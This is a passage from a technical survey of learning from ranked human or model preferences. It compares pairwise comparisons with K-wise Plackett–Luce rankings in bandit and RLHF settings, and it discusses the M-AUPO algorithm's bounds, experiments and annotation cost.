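A ranking of five options contains ten pairwise results but is worth only 5.4 separate comparisons, because the ten results depend on one another. If a beats b and b beats c in the ranking, then a must also beat c.

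The comparison changes if effort is measured by reading time. A pair gives 0.25 per response read, the best of five gives 0.16 and a full ranking of five gives 0.54. An annotator who reads five responses and names only the best therefore provides less than a third of what a full ranking would. But the calculation assumes that people sort the lower places as carefully as they choose the first, which is doubtful for long lists.

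### When the options are not alike

If one option is 5 units better than four equal ones, it wins 97 percent of the time. Observing the winner gives only about 0.05 units of information, while observing the full ranking gives 1.95. Nearly all of the ranking's information is about the order of the four weaker options, so it helps with ranking the whole list but does little to identify the best option.

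The lower bounds above also describe hard problems, in which the best option is only slightly better than the rest. A large set can help a lot when the best option is far ahead. Suppose one option in 100 is 6.9 units better than the others, which are equal. A person offered all 100 options picks the best one 91 percent of the time, so a few rounds will identify it. With pairs, the learner needs at least 50 comparisons to try every option once.

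All of this relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which near-copies can break. Suppose people choose tea and coffee equally often when offered one of each. If they are offered tea and two identical cups of coffee, they will probably still choose tea half the time and each cup of coffee a quarter of the time. Rank-breaking would then estimate that tea beats coffee with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, instead of one half. This could easily happen in practice, because a language model sampled several times on one prompt often produces near-copies.

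### Regret when the learner offers sets

Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, find the same pattern for regret. The learner may offer any set of up to K options, and its regret in a round is the average shortfall of the options in the set, measured in Plackett–Luce weights, e^(reward), instead of rewards. For a fixed gap between the best option and the second best, the lowest achievable regret is of order

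(n/m) · log T.

The size limit K does not appear. The algorithm, MaxMin-UCB, never offers more than m + 1 options. It keeps an upper confidence bound on every pairwise win probability, lists the plausible winners, and builds each set by repeatedly adding the strongest opponent of the options already in it. Once only one plausible winner is left, it offers that option alone.

This result depends on defining regret as the average shortfall over the set. The main term of the algorithm's regret bound is proportional to 1/(m + 1). If regret were the sum of the shortfalls instead, the regret from each round could be up to m + 1 times as large, and the advantage of longer rankings would disappear from the bound. Rankings reduce the number of rounds, but not necessarily the number of poor options that people see.

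In a second version of the problem, the learner must always offer exactly K options and receives a full ranking of them, and the goal is to offer the K best. Saha and Gopalan give the example of a drinks company choosing which products to stock. Regret is of order ((n − K)/K) · log T, divided by the gap between the K-th best option and the next. Offering the best set still produces informative rankings, whereas comparing the best option with itself gives no information.

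In simulations with 50 options and a size limit of 40, regret fell in both versions as m increased. In the first version, MaxMin-UCB also offers larger sets when m is larger, so the ranking may not account for the whole drop.

### Multi-dueling bandits

Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Dueling Bandits*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They prove a regret bound that tightens as the learner compares more options at once. Their algorithm, MultiRUCB, offers all the plausible winners if they fit into a set of K. If there are too many, it draws K of them at random, making sure that its current favourite is included about half the time. The main term of one of its bounds is proportional to

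((K + 1)/(K − 1)) · log T.

The factor in front is 3 for pairs, 1.5 for sets of five and 1.13 for sets of sixteen.

The difference comes from the feedback. In this version, called the multi-dueling bandit problem, the learner sees the result of every pair in the set, so a larger set reveals more of the order. In Saha and Gopalan's results for winners, the amount revealed stays fixed as the set grows. Regret is an average over the set in both cases, but Du and colleagues measure it in win probabilities and assume that these are linear in the reward difference.

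They also assume that every pair's result is independent, which makes the feedback richer than a ranking. Five equally good options then give ten independent comparisons, which provide 5 units of Fisher information under Bradley–Terry, compared with 2.72 for a full ranking. Independent results for three equal options also form a cycle a quarter of the time, which is impossible in a ranking. The regret proof hardly uses this extra information because it bounds the error for each pair separately, so the same argument should work for full rankings.

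Ten results per round improve the bound at most threefold. This is because the proof counts only one useful comparison in a round whenever all the plausible winners fit into the set, since only the best option and one rival may be left. When many options are equally hard to rule out, the true gain could be much larger.

### When rewards vary from round to round

When rewards are fixed, the learner can recover the size of a reward difference from how often each option wins. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when rewards vary. The paper compares its learner with the best fixed option in hindsight. The rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model with rewards divided by a temperature τ, so a small τ means little noise.

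Their counterexample has two options and τ = 0.1. Option b always has reward 0, and option a's reward changes from customer to customer.

| | Option a's reward | Average | Chance that a ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −0.5 for 31% of customers, 0.15 for 69% | −0.05 | 0.568 |
| Case 2 | −0.02 for 58% of customers, 0.1 for 42% | 0.03 | 0.568 |

Option b is better in the first case and option a in the second, but the rankings have the same distribution in both, because a ranking gives customers who strongly dislike option a no more weight than those who mildly prefer it. Whatever the learner does, it loses at least about 0.019 per round in one of the two cases, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The example requires no adversary, only customers with different preferences. Differences among annotators also made the Bradley–Terry model fail in the earlier mixtures. Ranking every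 option in every round does not help, since with only two options a pairwise comparison is already a full ranking.

Liu and colleagues recover sublinear regret if the total change in rewards over T rounds grows more slowly than T. The learner breaks the rankings from a window of recent rounds into pairs and inverts the logistic curve to estimate the current rewards. It then passes the estimates to a standard algorithm for numerical scores. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated rankings. The error bound contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)², which is about 14 at τ = 1 and 49 million at τ = 0.1, because dividing by a small τ magnifies every reward difference and again saturates the logistic curve.

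Customers with a memory may instead rank options by their average reward so far. That average changes by at most 2/t in round t, so old rankings stay relevant. If customers rank every option in each round and τ is constant, the learner can achieve sublinear regret no matter how the rewards change. But this requires some noise in the rankings. When τ shrinks fast enough with T, regret is again linear, up to logarithms, because the learner sees only which average is higher and cannot tell when that is about to change.

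The results also apply to games. If every player in a repeated game has average regret of at most ε, their combined play over time is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by committing in advance to one fixed action. If players adjust their strategies slowly, their rewards also change slowly, so the condition on total change holds. A platform such as a dating service could therefore compute an approximate equilibrium from its users' rankings alone.

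Liu and colleagues tested the method on choosing between four language models for a user, with rankings based on a reward model's scores. Average regret fell over time. Their other simulations gave each player ten options and ran for ten million rounds. These simulations estimated rewards from windows of at least 50,000 rounds, which is far more rankings than any single user would provide.

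## Choosing whole sets of options to rank

Liu and colleagues estimate every option's reward separately, so their learner can't use a ranking of ten options to learn about an eleventh. With linear rewards, a learner can use each ranking to learn about the d feature weights, which also determine the rewards of all other options, including responses to other prompts. The learner then has to choose which K options to put in each ranking.

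### Bounds that got worse as rankings got longer

Longer rankings contain more information, but *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) points out that the earlier guarantees for linear rewards got weaker as K grew, and discusses three such results.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a fixed dataset of ranked responses, so the learner doesn't choose which responses to compare. They show that the response with the highest fitted reward can have a true reward at least 0.1 below that of the best response, however large the dataset is. They address this with pessimism, which lowers the estimated rewards of responses that the dataset hardly covers.

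Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, let the learner choose which of many fixed lists people should rank. Before collecting any rankings, their algorithm, Dope, sets how often to use each list by maximising the determinant of a matrix that adds up the feature differences within the lists. They prove that this choice also minimises the largest total uncertainty of any list, and that the learner needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, where d is the number of features. With ten features, the limit is 55 lists, however many are available.

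In *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024), the learner can pick any K options from one long list. There are too many possible sets to check them all, so the paper's algorithm, DopeWolfe, checks a random sample at each optimisation step.

The table follows the summary by Lee and colleagues. It omits logarithmic factors and, in the first three rows, a factor exponential in B. The last column shows how many rankings each bound requires at K = 5, relative to K = 2.

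| Work | What the learner chooses | Bound on the error | Rankings at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | nothing | K²√(d/T) | 39 times as many |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | which fixed list to rank | K³d/√T | 244 times as many |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | K options from one list | K³d/√T | 244 times as many |
| Lee and colleagues | up to K options for each prompt | d/√(KT) | 0.4 times as many |

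The growth in the first three rows cannot reflect a real disadvantage of longer rankings, because a learner could keep one random pair from each ranking, discard the rest and have ordinary pairwise data. Part of the growth for Dope comes from the error measure Mukherjee and colleagues use, which sums squared errors over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a list.

### How M-AUPO builds a set

In each round of M-AUPO, Lee and colleagues' algorithm, the learner receives a random prompt and offers up to K of the N available options, and a person ranks all the options offered. The goal is a final policy with a small suboptimality gap, so the quality of the options offered during learning doesn't matter.

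M-AUPO measures the uncertainty of a pair by u(a, b)² = zᵀH⁻¹z, where z is the difference between the two options' features and H adds up the information from past rankings, as in the earlier ellipsoid formula. One version of the algorithm uses rank-breaking. Its score for a set S is

f(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ σ′(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) · u(a, b)², summed over all pairs in S.

The sum estimates how much the ranking would add to H, and the slope σ′ gives less weight to pairs in which one option is strongly favored. The other version uses the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. For each place in the ranking, it measures how widely the features of the unplaced options spread around their mean, weighting each option by its estimated chance of taking that place. The score is the average of these measurements. For a pair, both scores equal ½σ′u².

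Finding the set with the highest Plackett–Luce score is NP-hard in general, so M-AUPO builds its sets greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring pair, then repeatedly adds the option that raises the score most. It stops at K options, or earlier if every addition would lower the score. With rank-breaking, adding an option to a set of n changes the score by

(s − f(S))/(n + 1),

where s is the sum of the new option's terms with the n options already in the set.

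Suppose the learner is unsure about the weight of only one feature and currently estimates it as zero. Options A, B, C and D have values 0, 4, 2 and 0 for this feature. In suitable units, each pair's term is the squared difference between its values, so A and B score 16/2 = 8. Adding C keeps the score at (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8. Adding D instead raises it to (16 + 0 + 16)/3 ≈ 10.7, so M-AUPO offers A, B and D.

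A and D may well be near-copies, and the score does not penalize choosing both. Under Plackett–Luce, a second result against B is useful, but the model is least reliable with near-copies, as the earlier example of two identical cups of coffee showed.

After each ranking, M-AUPO updates its weights θ̂ without refitting them to the whole history. In the Plackett–Luce version it takes one step for each place, and in the rank-breaking version one for each pair. Apart from a cap on the length of the weights, each step is

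θ̂ ← θ̂ − η·H̃⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the log loss on that place or pair, H̃ is H plus η times the curvature from the current ranking so far, and η = (1 + 3√2·B)/2. The weights move least in directions about which past rankings were already informative. The cost of an update does not grow with the number of rounds.

### Why larger sets need fewer rounds

For the Plackett–Luce version, Lee and colleagues prove that the final suboptimality gap is at most of order

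(d/T)·√(Σ_t 1/|S_t|) + e^(6B)·d²K⁴/T,

up to logarithms and powers of B. If every set has K options, the first term is d/√(KT). The number of rounds needed for a given gap then falls in proportion to K, so sets of ten need a fifth as many rounds as pairs.

The argument for the first term has five steps.

1. On any prompt, let a* be the best option and â the final policy's choice. The final weights rate â at least as highly as a*, so the shortfall is at most β·u(a*, â), where β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, of order B√d. Uncertainty only falls over time, so the shortfall is also at most the average of β·u_t(a*, â) over all rounds.
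2. Set aside the warm-up rounds, in which some pair of options for the prompt still has large uncertainty. In the other rounds, a* and â differ by at most one unit of reward, so the slope σ′ for this pair is at least about 0.2.
3. M-AUPO could have offered a* and â. It starts from the highest-scoring pair and never lowers the score, so f(S_t) is at least ½σ′u_t(a*, â)², up to a constant. This holds for every pair at once, so it doesn't matter that the final policy depends on the answers.
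4. The product |S_t|·f(S_t) is the information that round t is expected to add to H. By the determinant argument used earlier for linear classes, these products add up to at most order d log T.
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √f(S_t) is at most √(Σ 1/|S_t|)·√(d log T). Multiplying by β/T gives the first term of the bound.

Larger sets help in step 4 because the total information is limited to about d log T, and a set of K options uses up K times its score. The scores therefore have to fall faster when K is larger.

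The warm-up rounds produce the second term. M-AUPO always includes the most informative pair, so every warm-up round noticeably reduces the uncertainty and there cannot be too many of them. The factor e^(6B) is about κ³ in the notation of earlier sections, although Lee and colleagues use κ for e^(−6B). The warm-up split is used only in the proof, as in the work of Bakhtiari and colleagues. The objection to their original version does not apply here, because M-AUPO uses reward only through the slopes, so nothing makes it abandon an uncertain pair.

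With d = 10, K = 5 and B = 1, and ignoring constants, this second term is so large that the first exceeds it only after about 3 × 10¹³ rounds. Until then, longer rankings make the guarantee worse because of the factor K⁴.

Lee and colleagues give two variations, both using rank-breaking. In the first, the learner also chooses the prompt, picking the one whose best set has the highest score, and the bound covers the worst prompt instead of the average one. The second is for learning with live users, and the learner starts each set with the option that currently looks best. If all sets have K options, weak regret is then of order d√(T/K), plus a term that depends on T only through logarithms. The guarantee does not limit how poor the other options in each set are.

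### Is the factor of √K real?

Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below order d/(K√T). This bound is lower than their upper bound by a factor of √K, which leaves open whether a better algorithm could make the number of rounds needed fall like 1/K² instead of 1/K.

Their proof uses options with feature vectors of length 1 and weights that are all +μ or −μ, so the learner has to find the sign of each weight. It bounds how much information a ranking can give about the signs. At each place in the ranking, an option contributes in proportion to its probability of taking that place. The proof replaces this probability with 1, which gives a bound proportional to K².

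The following refinement is not in the paper. All rewards in the construction lie between −1 and 1, so when m options remain, none takes the next place with probability above e²/m. If we keep this factor, an option's contributions over all places add up to at most a multiple of

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K ≤ 1 + log K,

instead of K. The rest of the proof goes through with a smaller μ replaced by a larger one, and the lower bound becomes

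d/√(K·(1 + log K)·T), up to constants, once T is large enough.

This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. It also agrees with the Fisher information calculation in the previous section, where a full ranking of K equally good options provided a little less than K units. So with rankings, the number of rounds needed cannot fall much faster than 1/K as K grows.

### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

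*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that rank-breaking ignores the dependence between comparisons that share a response, while the full likelihood accounts for it. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true weights with linear rewards, and that the full likelihood has the smaller asymptotic variance.

When the options are equally good, the difference is small. Rank-breaking needs about 4 percent more rankings than the full likelihood at K = 3, 9 percent more at K = 5 and 15 percent more at K = 10, and the excess never exceeds a third. But treating the pairs as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Their true variance is (K + 1)/3 times what the usual formula gives, which is 2 times at K = 5 and 3.7 times at K = 10.

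Lee and colleagues state the same leading term for the rank-breaking version of M-AUPO. The second term is e^(6B)·d²/T, which is smaller by a factor of K⁴. In the example above, the first term would exceed the second after about 80 million rounds. This result requires K² to be at most (2√6 + 12√3·B)·d. With B = 1, K can be at most 11 for five features and 229 for 2,048 features.

The proof for rank-breaking appears to have a gap. It uses a martingale argument that is valid only if the prediction for every pair is fixed before the ranking is observed. But the algorithm updates its weights after each pair, so later predictions depend on earlier results from the same ranking. The Plackett–Luce version avoids this because each place in the ranking is a new random choice, given the places above it.

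Suppose the learner in the earlier example adds eight options with value 2 to A and B. The rank-breaking score stays at 8, and M-AUPO accepts additions that leave the score unchanged, so it may offer all ten options. Ranking all ten gives only 1.6 times as much information about the weight as comparing A with B, although the leading term suggests a fivefold saving in rounds. Adding just one of these options would lower the Plackett–Luce score by 22 percent, so the version that uses that score would offer only A and B.

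Rank-breaking is easier to compute because the learner can calculate its score exactly. The Plackett–Luce score requires an average over possible rankings, which Lee and colleagues approximate with five simulated rankings. In their synthetic test with K = 10, 200 rounds took 1.3 seconds with rank-breaking and 6.9 seconds with the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. Rank-breaking also gave a smaller gap, which they attribute to the error in approximating the Plackett–Luce score.

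Other experiments do not settle which method is better. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to represent people with different priorities. On the UltraFeedback dataset, it did better with full rankings than with the same rankings split into pairs. This result may be specific to mixtures, because a full ranking helps identify which kind of person produced it, and splitting the ranking loses that information.

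Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained simulated robot arms on three tasks, using a vision-language model to rank three, four or five images at a time by progress on the task. A ranking method, either the full likelihood or rank-breaking, had the highest average success rate on two tasks, and a method using only pairs had the highest on the third. The ranking methods were tried with three ranking sizes, so their best result had more chances to come out ahead by luck.

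### How M-AUPO performed

Lee and colleagues compared M-AUPO with three other ways of choosing options. Uniform picks K options at random. Best&Ref pairs the option that currently looks best with a random one, to imitate XPO. DopeWolfe was designed for a single list, and here it treats each prompt separately.

The synthetic test had five features, 100 prompts, 100 options per prompt and 200 rounds, with results averaged over 20 runs. The other tests used 5,000 questions each from TREC-DL, with 100 candidate answers per question, and NECTAR, with seven. Their features were 2,048 numbers from the last layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the rankings. These tests lasted 20,000 rounds, with results averaged over ten runs.

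The table gives the gap at the end. The figures for the two datasets are rescaled, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Synthetic, full likelihood, K = 5 | Synthetic, rank-breaking, K = 5 | TREC-DL, K = 3 | NECTAR, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Best&Ref | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

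M-AUPO's gap also shrank as K increased, both on the synthetic data and on the two datasets. Comparing it with Uniform best tests its selection rule, because both methods can offer K options. M-AUPO's gap was at most half of Uniform's on the synthetic data and about a fifth to a quarter smaller on the datasets. In another synthetic test, most options had features unrelated to the true weights, and Uniform did much worse than M-AUPO.

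Best&Ref did worse than Uniform, which chooses sets at random, on the synthetic data and TREC-DL, but this is weak evidence about XPO. Best&Ref offers two options per round, while Uniform offers three or five. By the earlier calculation, a ranking of five similar options is worth about 5.4 pairwise comparisons. Best&Ref also drew its reference option from a uniform random policy, whereas XPO would draw it from a trained language model.

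DopeWolfe was also at a disadvantage in the comparison with M-AUPO. It was designed for a single prompt, and it did slightly better than M-AUPO in a test with only one. On TREC-DL, it sampled 1,000 of the 161,700 possible sets of three to keep the running time down.

The experiments leave other parts of the theory untested. The synthetic weights had length at most 1, so no pair was lopsided enough to test M-AUPO under saturation. On the datasets, Lee and colleagues drew each prompt's position in the list from an exponential distribution with rate 0.1. If they applied that rate to the raw position, 99 percent of rounds used roughly the first 46 of the 5,000 prompts, and the results show little about generalisation to new ones. The reported gap is also an average over all rounds so far, not the gap of the final policy.

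M-AUPO doesn't always use all K places. On the synthetic data, it used all of them when K was at most ten, but chose only about 20 options when K was 50. On NECTAR with K = 7, it chose 4.8 of the seven answers on average.

### When a ranking is worth the effort

In the bound d/√(KT), T is the number of rankings, but a longer ranking takes more work. Reaching a gap of ε takes about d²/(Kε²) rankings of K options each, so people read roughly d²/ε² responses in total, whatever K is. The bound alone therefore doesn't show that longer rankings reduce the total work if the work per ranking is proportional to K.

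The Fisher information figures from the previous section give a more precise answer. Suppose the annotator sorts the responses by judging two at a time. With the best method, sorting five takes up to seven judgments and sorting ten takes up to 22. A pair then provides 0.5 units of information per judgment, a ranking of five provides 0.39, and a ranking of ten provides 0.32. The order is reversed when information is measured per response read, with a ranking of ten providing the most, at 0.71 units.

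Rankings therefore save time when reading takes longer than judging. On these figures, ranking five responses is more efficient than comparing separate pairs unless one judgment takes more than about 3.7 times as long as reading one response. For ten responses, the limit is about 2.3. Rankings are thus more likely to save time when responses are long and clearly differ in quality than when they are short and hard to tell apart. As before, this assumes that annotators take equal care throughout a ranking.

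Katkuri and colleagues point out that a vision-language model used to supply the labels can rank several images in one query without getting tired, though a longer query may also contain images that are harder to tell apart. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists other problems with longer rankings, including ties, inconsistent model judges and cyclic preferences.

Annotators can give only the part of the ranking they are sure of and leave responses that seem equal unordered. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* handles the missing comparisons by adding up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that fit the answer. In the running example, if an annotator says only that a is best, the possible rankings are a-b-c and a-c-b, and their probabilities add up to the probability that a wins.

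### Rankings with general reward classes

M-AUPO and the three earlier methods have guarantees for linear rewards. For general function classes with online feedback, Wang and colleagues prove a gain from rankings by using each one as a source of several pairwise comparisons. Under Plackett–Luce, the results of pairs with no option in common are independent, so if a beats b and c beats d in the same ranking, the learner can count these as two separate comparisons.

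The preference-to-reward interface of Wang and colleagues makes m comparisons between a new trajectory τ and a fixed trajectory τ₀. With rankings, the learner puts K/2 copies of each into one query and gets K/2 independent results. This divides the earlier bound on the number of queries, of order κ²d²/ε₀², by a factor of order min{K, m}. In the example with 900,000 comparisons, putting five copies of each trajectory into a query would reduce the number of queries to about 180,000. Wang and colleagues doubt that people would give independent results. Somebody who sees five copies of the same two things will probably rank all five pairs alike, so the query would provide only one comparison.

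Using each option in only one pair would avoid the copies but would still discard most of the ranking's information. With ten equally good options, five such pairs provide 2.5 of the full ranking's 7.07 units of information.

In *Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback* (2025), Lee and Oh study a system that repeatedly offers a user a set of items and sees which one the user chooses. They use general functions to model each item's long-term value, but assume that the utilities determining the user's choices are linear. GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, allows general reward functions but only compares pairs.

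No published result appears to extend M-AUPO's guarantee to general reward classes. The likelihood-ratio argument from earlier still provides a confidence set, because it applies to any answer for which each candidate predicts a probability, including a full ranking. With N candidates, β = log(N/δ) still keeps the true reward function in the set. It is harder to choose the set of options and show that the gap shrinks as K grows. M-AUPO's proof relies on the matrix H to measure how much a ranking reveals about every other pair. For a general class, a version of the eluder dimension would have to do this for whole rankings, including options that the learner picks together before seeing any of their results.
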